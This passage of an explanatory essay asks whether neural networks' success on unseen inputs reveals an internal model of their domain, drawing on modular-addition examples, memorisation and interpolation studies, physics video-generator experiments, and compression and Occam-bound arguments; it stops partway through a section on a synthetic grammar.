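# Does generalisation beyond the training data reveal an internal model of the domain?

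## The question and the background it needs

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a trained system to give correct answers to inputs that were not in its training data. Modern systems often generalise, but researchers disagree about what this reveals. Some take it as a sign that the system has an internal model of its subject, such as arithmetic, the streets of a city or the world that people write about. Others think a large store of examples and narrow rules could produce the same answers.

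An example from arithmetic shows how the two views differ. Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers 0 to 112 and works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The result is the ordinary total, minus 113 if that total is 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 12,769 ordered pairs to add. Suppose one program stores a table of answers to most of these pairs, and another stores the rule. Both answer correctly for every pair in the table, so those answers can't be used to tell the programs apart. Only the program with the rule can answer for the pairs missing from the table.

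Which of the two does a trained neural network resemble? Testing it on missing pairs can rule out the bare table, but a third program could also pass most of these tests. It keeps the table and fills any gap with the average of the entries on either side. For 60 + 70, it looks up 60 + 69 (which is 16) and 60 + 71 (which is 18) and returns 17, the correct answer. Researchers call this interpolation, which means answering a new case by blending the answers to nearby known ones. As long as both neighbours are in the table, and 0 counts as the neighbour of 112, the method fails only where the true answer is 0 or 112, because there the answers jump from one end of the range to the other. For 60 + 53, the true answer is 0, but the program averages 112 and 1 and returns 56.5. It therefore fails on two in every 113 sums. Although the program has no rule for the wrap-around, it would get a perfect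 score on twenty such gaps chosen at random about seven times in ten.

### Networks, training and testing

A neural network is a computer program whose design borrows loosely from the brain. Mathematically it is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes a network as a chain of such steps, in which layer $j$ computes

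$$x_j = \sigma_j(W_j x_{j-1} + b_j).$$

Here $x_{j-1}$ is the incoming list, $W_j$ and $b_j$ hold the layer's parameters, and $\sigma_j$ is most often the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The first list, $x_0$, is the input, which for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers. The last list is the output, perhaps the probability that the picture shows a cat. The lists in between are the network's activations. Parameters stay fixed after training, but activations change with every input, so a researcher who wants to know what a network represents about a particular case usually looks at the activations.

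Training sets the parameters. A separate program, the optimiser, runs the network on an example and compares the output with the desired one. It then uses an algorithm called back-propagation to work out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many times across the whole dataset. Whatever ends up in the parameters is there because it lowered the error, and a table can do that as well as a rule can. Freeborn recounts an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017), who trained networks with millions of parameters on examples with random labels. The networks got every label right, which they could only do by storing the labels, since random labels follow no rule. Yet networks of the same kind, trained on the real labels, did well on new examples. Knowing how a network is built therefore does not show whether it has memorised,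 that is, stored information about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern supplies.

To test whether a network has learned more than its examples, researchers set aside some of the data before training, called the held-out test set, and score the network only on that. Keeping test data out of training is hard when the training data includes much of the internet. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, reports in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The most likely reason is that the earlier problems were in the training data, in which case the test measured memory.

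Large language models, the systems underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. In Mitchell's example, "deserved" should get a high probability after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and "grapes" a very low one. Nearly all these networks are transformers, a design for handling sequences. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, then updates each list layer by layer with information from the tokens before it. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion parameters.

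Training a network to predict text is not enough to make it a helpful assistant, so companies also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a new and usually smaller dataset. They train it on conversations and instructions, and on the choices of people paid to pick the best of several replies.

### The argument from unseen cases

The claim under examination fits into four lines:

1. The system is right on cases that it never saw in training.
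2. Stored cases cannot explain this.
3. So the system holds something more compact than its data.
4. That something is a model of how the domain works.

The domain is whatever the data are about. A domain model is an internal representation of the state or laws that determine the domain's behaviour. Most of the literature calls this a "world model", though definitions of that term vary a good deal.

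Every line is true of the program that holds the addition rule: it answers the missing pairs, no table could do so, the rule is far shorter than the table, and the rule is how addition modulo 113 works. The history of science has similar cases. Freeborn points to Tycho Brahe, whose careful records of Mars and Venus let him predict their positions over short periods by interpolation, and to Johannes Kepler, who could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Only Kepler's predictions followed from a model of the orbit. It is natural to suppose that a machine that keeps making correct predictions has also found a model of its domain.

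The program that averages neighbouring entries shows how the argument can fail early. It is right on nearly all the unseen pairs, and stored cases and a crude way of blending them fully explain its success. A tester who did not know about the blending would readily have accepted line 2.

The argument can also fail at its last step, because a system can learn something compact that is not a model of the domain. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a network that researchers trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those it had trained on, but the researchers noticed that it tended to classify a lesion as malignant when there was a ruler in the picture, because malignant lesions in their dataset more often had one beside them. A rule linking rulers to malignancy takes far less space than a store of photographs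 and keeps working on new photographs from the same collection, including held-out ones, but it is worthless as knowledge of skin disease. Researchers call this a heuristic, meaning a narrow rule that gives right answers on some inputs without representing the full state or law.

Mitchell's essay also describes a 2019 language model that judged whether one sentence logically implies another. It scored very well on a dataset made to test that ability, largely by using heuristics based on superficial cues, such as how many words the two sentences shared. Its performance fell dramatically on sentences where those cues did not help.

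### Optimists and doubters

The best-known statement of the optimistic view comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Miessler (2026) recalls in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* that Sutskever made it in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out, in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. He argued that text is a projection of the world, so a network that learns to predict the next word accurately across many different texts has to learn about what lies behind them, including people and their circumstances, hopes and motives. He said the network ends up with a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of all that. This claim is stronger than the four-line argument needs, since it covers the human world in general rather than one well-defined domain.

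Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) counts Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and the researcher Chris Olah on the same side. Hinton returned to the subject in October 2026 at the Starmus festival in Tenerife. According to ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026), he argued that "hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact, do not prove a lack of understanding, because people also reconstruct memories and confabulate about things they believe they know. He spoke of understanding and did not mention internal models by name. His point is a fair answer to one objection, but it is not evidence that language models have internal models, since a system may make things up whether or not it has a good model of its domain.

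Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, took the opposite view in Seoul the same month. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that he said large language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning went much further in 2022, writing that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Both LeCun and Sutskever had a commercial interest in the question. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing world models with a different design, and Sutskever was speaking for the firm that had just released GPT-4.

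Other doubters disagree about what the systems have instead of a model. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, attributes much of their success to approximate retrieval from a vast memorised store. Quanta's article instead describes "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules of thumb, some of which may contradict each other. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, opens with a synthesised video of a chess game in which a player slides his opponent's pawn sideways across several squares.

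Mitchell's position in 2026 is milder. Whatever world models these systems may have, she writes in The Yale Review, "those internal models are not like ours". Her evidence is that they fail unevenly. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 whatever the size of the kiwis. In 2025 all the models they tested did substantially worse on such variants than on the originals. Newer models may do better, so it is safer to use the result to illustrate how a high score can mislead than to measure current systems.

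The division between the two camps is less clear than the quotations suggest. In the autumn of 2025 Sutskever said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is in tension with his 2023 remarks but does not contradict them, since a model of the world can be real and still patchy. Freeborn defends roughly that position for deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) as a whole. He argues that such systems often do have adequate internal models, but that their competence tends to consist of locally reliable fragments and is seldom unified by a few general principles. He sets language models aside as a harder case, because one must first ask whether the system understands language and then, separately, whether that gives it any understanding of the world. In a 2022 survey on something close to the first question, language-processing researchers split almost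 evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

### Why the answer matters

Someone who has read the code of the three addition programs can tell, without running them, which of them will fail at 60 + 53. Nobody can read a large network this way, so its users mostly judge it by its past performance. How far they can trust that record on unfamiliar inputs depends on what produced it. If the network holds the rule, a modest number of tests is good evidence about all other inputs, but if it holds a patchwork, each test is evidence about little beyond similar inputs.

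Quanta's article describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. It became nearly perfect at giving routes between any two points, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. A program with a consistent internal street map could have found detours. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a similar failure in a system that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bat a ball at bricks. Moving the paddle up or down by a few pixels, which would hardly trouble a human player, made the system's performance collapse. Nobody could have predicted either failure from the earlier scores.

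Freeborn notes that the question also bears on whether engineers should keep making networks larger or build causal structure into them by hand. It affects how to interpret exam results, too. A person who passes the bar exam can probably handle legal questions that the exam left out, because in people one skill is a fair guide to similar skills, and no candidate has memorised a large part of the internet. Examiners rely on both facts, but neither can be taken for granted when a language model passes the same exam.

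## What counts as beyond the training data

A held-out test guarantees only that its exact cases were absent from training. If a model is trained on an addition table without 60 + 70, it can easily fill the gap when every neighbouring sum is present, but this is much harder when a whole block of sums around it is missing too. A correct answer is stronger evidence that the model isn't relying on stored examples when the case is further from those examples, so the argument from unseen cases requires a measure of distance. Researchers have several, but one of the best known is useless for this purpose.

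### Memorisation

The exact definition of memorisation in wide use is counterfactual. It compares training runs that include example $i$, with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$, with runs that leave it out:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P(\text{answers } y_i \text{ to } x_i \mid i \text{ in training}) - P(\text{answers } y_i \text{ to } x_i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

The probabilities cover the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. A score of 1 means that the system gets the example right only if it has trained on it, and 0 means that leaving it out makes no difference. (Counting the bits that a network stores per parameter is a separate way to measure memorisation.)

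On this definition, the bare addition table scores 1 on every pair and the program with the rule scores 0. The program that averages neighbouring entries also scores 0, except on the few pairs where averaging fails, even though it is still a table. A low score therefore shows that a system doesn't depend on a particular example, but the system may well depend on neighbouring examples.

The random-label experiment that Freeborn recounts comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). It used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. A network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted all the random labels but scored 9.78% on new photographs, no better than guessing. With the true labels, it again reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on new photographs.

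These figures give a rough estimate of the average memorisation score. Removing one photograph out of 50,000 hardly changes a network, so its accuracy on a left-out photograph should be close to its test accuracy. The average score is therefore about 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with true ones. With true labels, roughly one in seven of the network's correct answers in training depended on its having seen that particular photograph.

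In other runs, the team randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted every label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so a single network can both learn a pattern and memorise the exceptions to it. On ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels.

Until then, a common explanation of good test scores was that a learner with limited capacity cannot store noise, and can fit its data only by finding the pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment challenged this view. If training could reach only simple functions, random labels should have produced high training error, and they did not. Line 2 of the argument therefore can't be supported by claiming that a network of this kind was unable to store its cases. The experiment doesn't show that networks store real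 data to the same extent, and the gap between 0.14 and 0.90 suggests that they don't.

### Interpolation as a matter of geometry

In the sense used so far, interpolation means blending the answers to nearby cases. Many papers use a geometric definition instead, which concerns only where the new case lies. It treats each input as a point with one coordinate for every number in it. The convex hull of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is the set of all their weighted averages:

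$$\mathrm{Hull} = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = 1 \Big\}$$

For points on a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest to the largest. For points on a flat board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point inside the hull or on its boundary is a case of interpolation, and a point outside is a case of extrapolation. (Confusingly, researchers also say that a model "interpolates" when it fits its training data perfectly, which is the meaning in the title of *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.)

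Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that networks' good performance can't be confined to the convex hull of the training data, because with more than about 100 dimensions new points almost never fall inside it. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, and extra dimensions add a great many directions. The outermost 5% of the radius contains less than 10% of a flat disc's area but 99.4% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume, so nearly all points in the ball lie close to its surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also concludes that generalising on high-dimensional data requires extrapolation, even when the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases.

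For points drawn evenly from a $d$-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that as $d$ grows, the chance of a new point landing inside the hull goes to 0 if the number of training points $N$ stays below

$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

With $d = 100$ this is $2^{50}/100$, or about 11 trillion points. They also state that the chance goes to 1 above this number, but this second claim looks wrong. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) and *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) report that the number of points needed to fill out a ball grows faster than exponentially. For a cube the growth is exponential. So 11 trillion is better read as a minimum, which strengthens the main claim.

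Results on real data were similar. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and used its activations, rather than the pixels, as coordinates. With 10 of the 512 activations, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, only 1% did. By the geometric definition, then, nearly every photograph is a case of extrapolation, whether or not the classifier gets it right.

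Whether an input counts as beyond the training data can also depend on how it is written. If the sum 60 + 70 is written as the point (60, 70), it lies well inside the hull of the other sums. But programmers often give a network each number as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. No list of 0s and 1s is a weighted average of other such lists, so every sum is then outside the hull of all the others, even though the arithmetic is no harder.

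In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found that most test points lay inside the hull in the last hidden layer of the typical networks he studied. This conflicts with the ImageNet figures above, but he also found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. Both papers therefore reject the idea that hull membership determines whether a network will succeed.

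### Holding back more than single cases

Other ways to describe the distance between training and test do separate easy cases from hard ones. A researcher can:

- measure how far each test case lies from the nearest training example, and see whether accuracy falls with distance;
- hold out combinations, for instance by training on red balls and blue squares and testing on red squares;
- hold out a region, such as every sum in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60;
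- test on greater length, such as nine-digit sums after training on sums of up to five digits;
- change the rules, for instance by asking for sums in base 9 after training on ordinary ones.

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to add two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the roughly 10,000 sums, it got all the rest right. They then held out only a square of 441 sums around 50 + 50 and trained it again on the others, which made up more than 95% of the sums and still included every number. The model answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed in the middle.

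The hole appeared wherever the researchers put the square. It also appeared in addition modulo 113, in larger models including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and when the numbers ran up to 500. GPT-2 had no hole when the square was only 10 wide. The researchers concluded that the models rely on surrounding cases and have not learned a rule. The models' method was also more local than interpolating across the gap, which would have given exact answers for ordinary addition. For example, the average of 39 + 50 and 61 + 50 is 100, which is also 50 + 50.

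Teaching the model to write out its working, one digit at a time, changed which sums it could do. It could now do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, which no training example contained, whereas the model could learn 4 + 4 from the units column of many other sums. Its success now depended on having seen each step rather than on having seen nearby sums. What counts as a nearby case therefore depends on how a system does the task.

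The experiment does not fully support its conclusion. The network that got everything right and the network with the hole were trained on different data. The hole is good evidence that the second network has no general rule for addition, but the first could have found one with the help of the 441 sums missing from the second's training data. Hu and colleagues repeated the test in a setting where earlier researchers had found that networks learn a general algorithm for modular addition long after fitting their training data. When some of the examples were removed, a wide gap between training and test accuracy remained. This shows that whether a network finds a rule can depend on which examples it is trained on. It does not show what a network does after training on a fair sample of all the examples.

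The same team got more encouraging results when it tested models on sums longer than their training examples. It fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on sums of one to five digits, put a short program for column addition into each example, and trained the model to recite each step as it applied it. The model then got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when trained on worked steps without the program. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 examples of this kind to exceed 95% on twelve-digit sums. These models could apply a rule to sums much longer than their examples when someone supplied the rule, but this doesn't show that they could infer it from examples.

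Tests with changed rules can expose errors that don't lower a system's scores on ordinary tests. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, and that has learned to represent pedestrians as red lights. The system still stops whenever it should, so the mistake matters only when engineers reuse what it has learned in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people.

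### Balls, lamps and boxes

Simulated physics suits such tests because researchers set the true law and choose exactly what to leave out of the training data. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on simulated shapes, so no earlier training could have supplied the answers. In the simplest task, a generator received three frames of a ball moving at constant speed and had to produce the rest of the video. The largest training set had 3 million videos. For new balls within the trained ranges of speed and size, the average velocity error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gave on true videos. Outside those ranges, it was 0.427. Larger models and more videos reduced the error inside the ranges but did not consistently reduce it outside them.

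The generator did better on held-out combinations. The team made scenes from eight kinds of object, four at a time, and kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. When the generator had trained on 6 combinations, human judges called 67% of its videos of new combinations physically abnormal. The figure fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and 10% with 60. For combinations in the training set it was 2 or 3% throughout, so the improvement on new combinations came from greater variety in the training data.

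The researchers also removed a range of speeds from the middle of the training data. When a generator was trained only on slow balls (1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), the speed of a medium-speed ball tended to drift towards one of the training speeds. With a narrower gap, the speeds were mostly right. For collisions, they plotted the starting speeds of the two balls against each other and cut squares out of the training region. Errors in squares surrounded by training data were almost as low as in the training region, while errors outside the convex hull of the training data were large. The hull therefore helps predict errors here, where there are only two coordinates and both affect the outcome. But the drift at medium speeds shows that a wide enough gap inside the hull also causes failure.

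Kang and colleagues interpreted the generators' errors as imitation of the closest training example, with closeness depending most on colour, then on size, velocity and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator that received a red square turned it into a ball, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests of this kind. When the training videos showed fast balls moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed in mid-flight. A generator that had learned the law of inertia should have kept the ball moving in the same direction.

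Later work is less one-sided. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six existing video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. A real pendulum's period grows as it swings wider, by 7.1% between 10 and 60 degrees. The lamps in the training videos mostly made small movements, and the terms behind this effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement of the swing. When the researchers released the lamp from various angles and supplied two seconds of true motion to continue, five of the six generators still reproduced the effect, which simple imitation of the most common training videos would not produce.

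It is harder to say how far beyond the training data this was. All six generators had already trained on other video, and nobody has counted how many pendulums it contained, although none of the generators could produce a normal swing before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also count a law as learned whenever the motion obeys it in unseen cases, whatever form it takes inside the model, so their result concerns behaviour. Most of the generators also needed the two seconds of motion. From a single frame, only Wan showed the slowing, in three of four runs, and another generator left the lamp motionless at 60 degrees.

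*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave models single frames from 300 pairs of almost identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting a few millimetres before or past the point where it would fall off a table. Random guessing would get both outcomes of a pair right 25% of the time, and the best of 11 video generators averaged 18.3%. A score below chance doesn't require a preference for wrong answers, because a system that ignores the difference between the pictures gets 0% and unclear videos counted as errors. But when the researchers moved objects by the same amount without changing the true outcome, the generators changed their predictions about as often as when the outcome did change. A model that answered in words from the same pictures changed its answer on 61% of the moves that changed the outcome and 15% of those that didn't, so the pictures contained the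 necessary information.

Both studies include Wan and two other generators. Luo and colleagues used them without fine-tuning on the task, so the results are compatible, and both suggest that the generators have trouble working out the situation from one picture. The paired pictures also show a weakness in using distance to measure novelty. Two pictures can be nearly identical pixel for pixel and have opposite outcomes, so imitating the nearest training example may give the wrong answer. A useful distance has to count the features that decide the outcome, and a researcher must know those features before measuring it.

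### What data cannot settle

Nothing in Kang's training videos ruled out a world in which very fast balls behave differently. The generators' predictions for such balls did not contradict the data, though they were wrong about the simulator. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make this point with a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs. Suppose the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. The classifier could report the animal in the picture, or it could report that animal if the pixel is red and the other animal if it is yellow. Both rules are right on every training example, and a network can represent them almost equally easily, but they give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow.

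The training data fit both rules, so they can't be the reason nobody expects a real classifier to follow the second. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in 1946 with the word "grue". In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, it means green until January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald observed so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue. Whether "green" is the simpler idea depends on which words we start with, because people who grew up with "grue" as a basic word would need a date to define "green".

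Aaronson and colleagues answer by assuming that the world comes divided into features and that a learner should prefer rules that use few of them. "Green" needs only the kind of stone, whereas "grue" also needs the date. They prove that if the true rule and the candidate rules each use at most $k$ of $n$ features, then about

$$\frac{d + k \log n}{\epsilon}$$

examples (ignoring smaller factors) are enough for any candidate that fits them all to have an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, with high probability. Here $d$ measures how varied the candidate rules are. The guarantee extends to a new distribution as long as the features that the true rule and the learned rule use are distributed as they were in training. Everything else may change completely. A classifier that ignores the top-left pixel is therefore safe when the pixel turns yellow. The theorem offers no help with Kang's fast balls,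 because there the feature that changed is speed, which the true law uses.

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some functions over others when several fit the data. Designers sometimes build this bias in deliberately. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Jeff Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained two small networks to copy five-digit binary numbers. They used the 16 even numbers, which end in 0, for training and the 16 odd ones, which end in 1, for testing. Both networks copied every training number correctly. A standard network, with separate weights for each position, copied 12% of the odd numbers, because nothing in training had adjusted its weights for a final 1. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, copied all of them, because what it learned about a 1 in other positions also applied to the last.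 Its perfect score on the odd numbers came partly from the 16 examples and partly from its designers' choice to use the same weights at every position.

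## Compression and what it says about structure

When several rules fit the same data, a learner needs a reason to prefer one, and a very old suggestion is to choose the shortest. The third line of the argument from unseen cases is a related claim, that a system which generalises holds something more compact than its data. We can make this claim precise by counting bits.

### Two-part descriptions

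Suppose someone wants to send a dataset $D$ to a colleague in as few bits as possible. She can send a model $M$ first and then add whatever the colleague still needs to recover the data exactly. The total description length is

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

A crude model makes the second term long because it leaves many errors to correct, while a model that includes every chance detail of the data makes the first term long. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total.

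In addition modulo 113, both people know the questions, so she only has to send the answers. An answer from 0 to 112 takes $\log_2 113$, or about 6.82 bits, so the full table of 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. The rule fits on one line of program code. If we allow 200 bits for it, enough for 25 characters, the total is 200 bits, because the rule gives every answer correctly and she has no corrections to send. That is less than a four-hundredth of the size of the table.

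The program that averages neighbouring entries comes in between. It can store every other column, 57 in all, in about 43,900 bits and compute the rest. Its averages are wrong in 112 places, and listing the corrections takes about 1,500 more bits. The total is roughly half the length of the table, so this program is also more compact than its data, although it has no rule for the wrap-around.

For small moduli, the table is shorter than the rule. Modulo 5, the table has 25 entries of about 2.3 bits each, or 58 bits in all, while the rule still takes about 200 bits. A learner that always chose the shorter description would memorise the small tables and use the rule from modulo 9 upwards.

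Kolmogorov complexity is the theoretical limit of this idea. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then halts. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, but the shortest program for a typical record of a million coin flips is about as long as the record. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so in practice researchers find only upper bounds. A 4,000-bit description of the addition table would prove that 4,000 bits are enough, but it wouldn't rule out the 200-bit one.

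### Why a short rule deserves some trust

A theorem often called the Occam bound connects length with accuracy. Take $n$ independent training examples from some distribution, and fix the description language before looking at them. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every rule with a description of $L$ bits satisfies

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

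The true error is the share of cases from the training distribution that the rule gets wrong. For a single rule chosen in advance, the chance that its training error is more than $\epsilon$ below its true error is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. But a learner chooses its rule after seeing the data, and among many rules one may fit by luck. There are at most $2^L$ descriptions of $L$ bits, so a lucky fit is less likely among short rules, and the term $L \ln 2$ accounts for the number of rules.

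Suppose the training set is a random 30% of the addition table, which is 3,831 sums, and $\delta$ is 0.05. For the 200-bit rule, the square root is 0.136. Since the rule makes no training errors, its true error is at most about 14%. For the 87,000-bit table, the square root is 2.8, so the bound is 281%, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 100%. Storing only the 3,831 sampled answers still gives a bound of 154%. In general, the bound is below 100% only if the rule takes up less than about 2.9 bits per training example.

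An empty bound does not show that a rule makes errors. A complete table of correct answers makes none, but counting the table's bits cannot establish that from a 30% sample. The 14-point bound is also looser than necessary, since a sharper version of the theorem, for rules with no training errors, omits the square root and the factor of 2 and gives 3.7%.

A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only when the test cases come from the training distribution. Suppose a rule adds modulo 113 but answers 0 whenever both numbers lie between 40 and 60. It might take 400 bits to describe. If none of the 3,831 training sums has both numbers in that range, the rule gets them all right and its bound is about 19 points. Yet it is wrong on 433 of the 441 sums where both numbers are in the range. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) makes the general point that guarantees of this kind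 suit stationary environments and not radically different ones. Aaronson and colleagues' theorem does cover some changes of distribution, but only because they add an assumption about which features matter.

### Measuring compression in a network

Any network that outputs probabilities can serve as a compressor. Arithmetic coding turns its predictions into a code in which an outcome with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a language model gives "deserved" a probability of one half, the word takes one bit, while "grapes", at one in a million, takes about 20. Training a language model to predict the next token minimises the average number of bits per token, so it directly shortens $L(D \mid M)$.

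Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, noted in 1950 that more accurate models of English could compress text into fewer bits. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues tested whether large language models could match standard lossless compressors, which allow a file to be recovered exactly.

Deciding how to count the size of the model itself is harder. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on about 7,000 gigabytes of text. Compared with that much text, the model's size hardly matters. But someone who uses the model to compress a one-gigabyte file must also send the model, which is 32 times as large as the file, unless the recipient already has it.

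Disk space also overstates how much a network has stored. To measure this, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a sequence carried 704. No rule can predict random tokens, so a network can compress a sequence below 704 bits only by memorising something about it. As they added sequences, the total stored in a network rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

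Other methods give somewhat different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the lower figure coming from synthetic facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower limit of 2.00 bits per parameter for a small set of extra weights trained in place of the whole model. The same paper shows why such measurements need a baseline. In one language model, training on random sequences reduced the number of bits needed to encode other, unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840. Training had shifted the model's predictions from ordinary text towards random tokens, which improved its predictions of sequences it had not memorised.

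These figures bear on line 2 of the argument, which denies that stored cases can explain success. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, measured on much smaller networks, holds for the 8-billion-parameter model, that model could store 3.6 gigabytes. This is about one part in 2,000 of its training text, so the model cannot be a plain copy of all that text. But 3.6 gigabytes is enough for several thousand books, so any particular answer could still come from memory. For small datasets, the calculation doesn't support line 2 at all. The labels of the 50,000 photographs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment amount to about 166,000 bits, and their network had 1.65 million parameters, about ten for every bit.

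Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the bit count to modular arithmetic, mostly division. They trained small transformers on half of each table. For the modulus 113, the training answers amount to about 43,300 bits. At the capacity they measured, 0.785 bits per parameter, storing those answers should take about 55,000 parameters. For several moduli, including 113, the smallest networks that got nearly all the training and test answers right had slightly fewer parameters than storage would require.

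This suggests that the networks had learned something more compact than their data, though the margin is thin and the capacity figure is only an estimate. Somewhat larger networks had enough capacity to memorise the answers, yet they reached high test accuracy with no delay after fitting the training set. Having enough capacity to memorise the data therefore doesn't prove that a network has done so.

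The Occam bound is hard to apply even to these small networks. At 32 bits per parameter, 55,000 parameters take up about 1.8 million bits, 40 times as many as the answers they would replace. A useful guarantee requires a much shorter description of what the network computes. Finzi and colleagues roughly estimate how much information a network has absorbed without using its file size. They plot its prediction error during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. Early in training, each example takes more bits to encode than it will at the end, and the total excess reflects how much the network had to learn.

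### Separating a grammar from its examples

Morris and colleagues also tried to separate a network's memory of its particular dataset from its knowledge of the process that generated the data. They counted as memory only the bits that the network saved when compressing the data beyond those saved by a reference model of the true process. That process is known exactly for random sequences but not for ordinary text, so for text they used another language model trained on more data as the reference.

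Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, avoided the stand-in by inventing a language. It has 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every sentence contains one token from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, with a token from category U at either the beginning or the end. A network that knows nothing gives all 60 tokens equal probability in each of the six positions, so a sentence costs

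$$6 \log_2 60 = 35.44 \text{ bits}.$$

A network that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training data, needs one bit for the position of U and $\log_2 10$ bits for each token:

$$1 + 6 \log_2 10 = 20.93 \text{ bits}.$$

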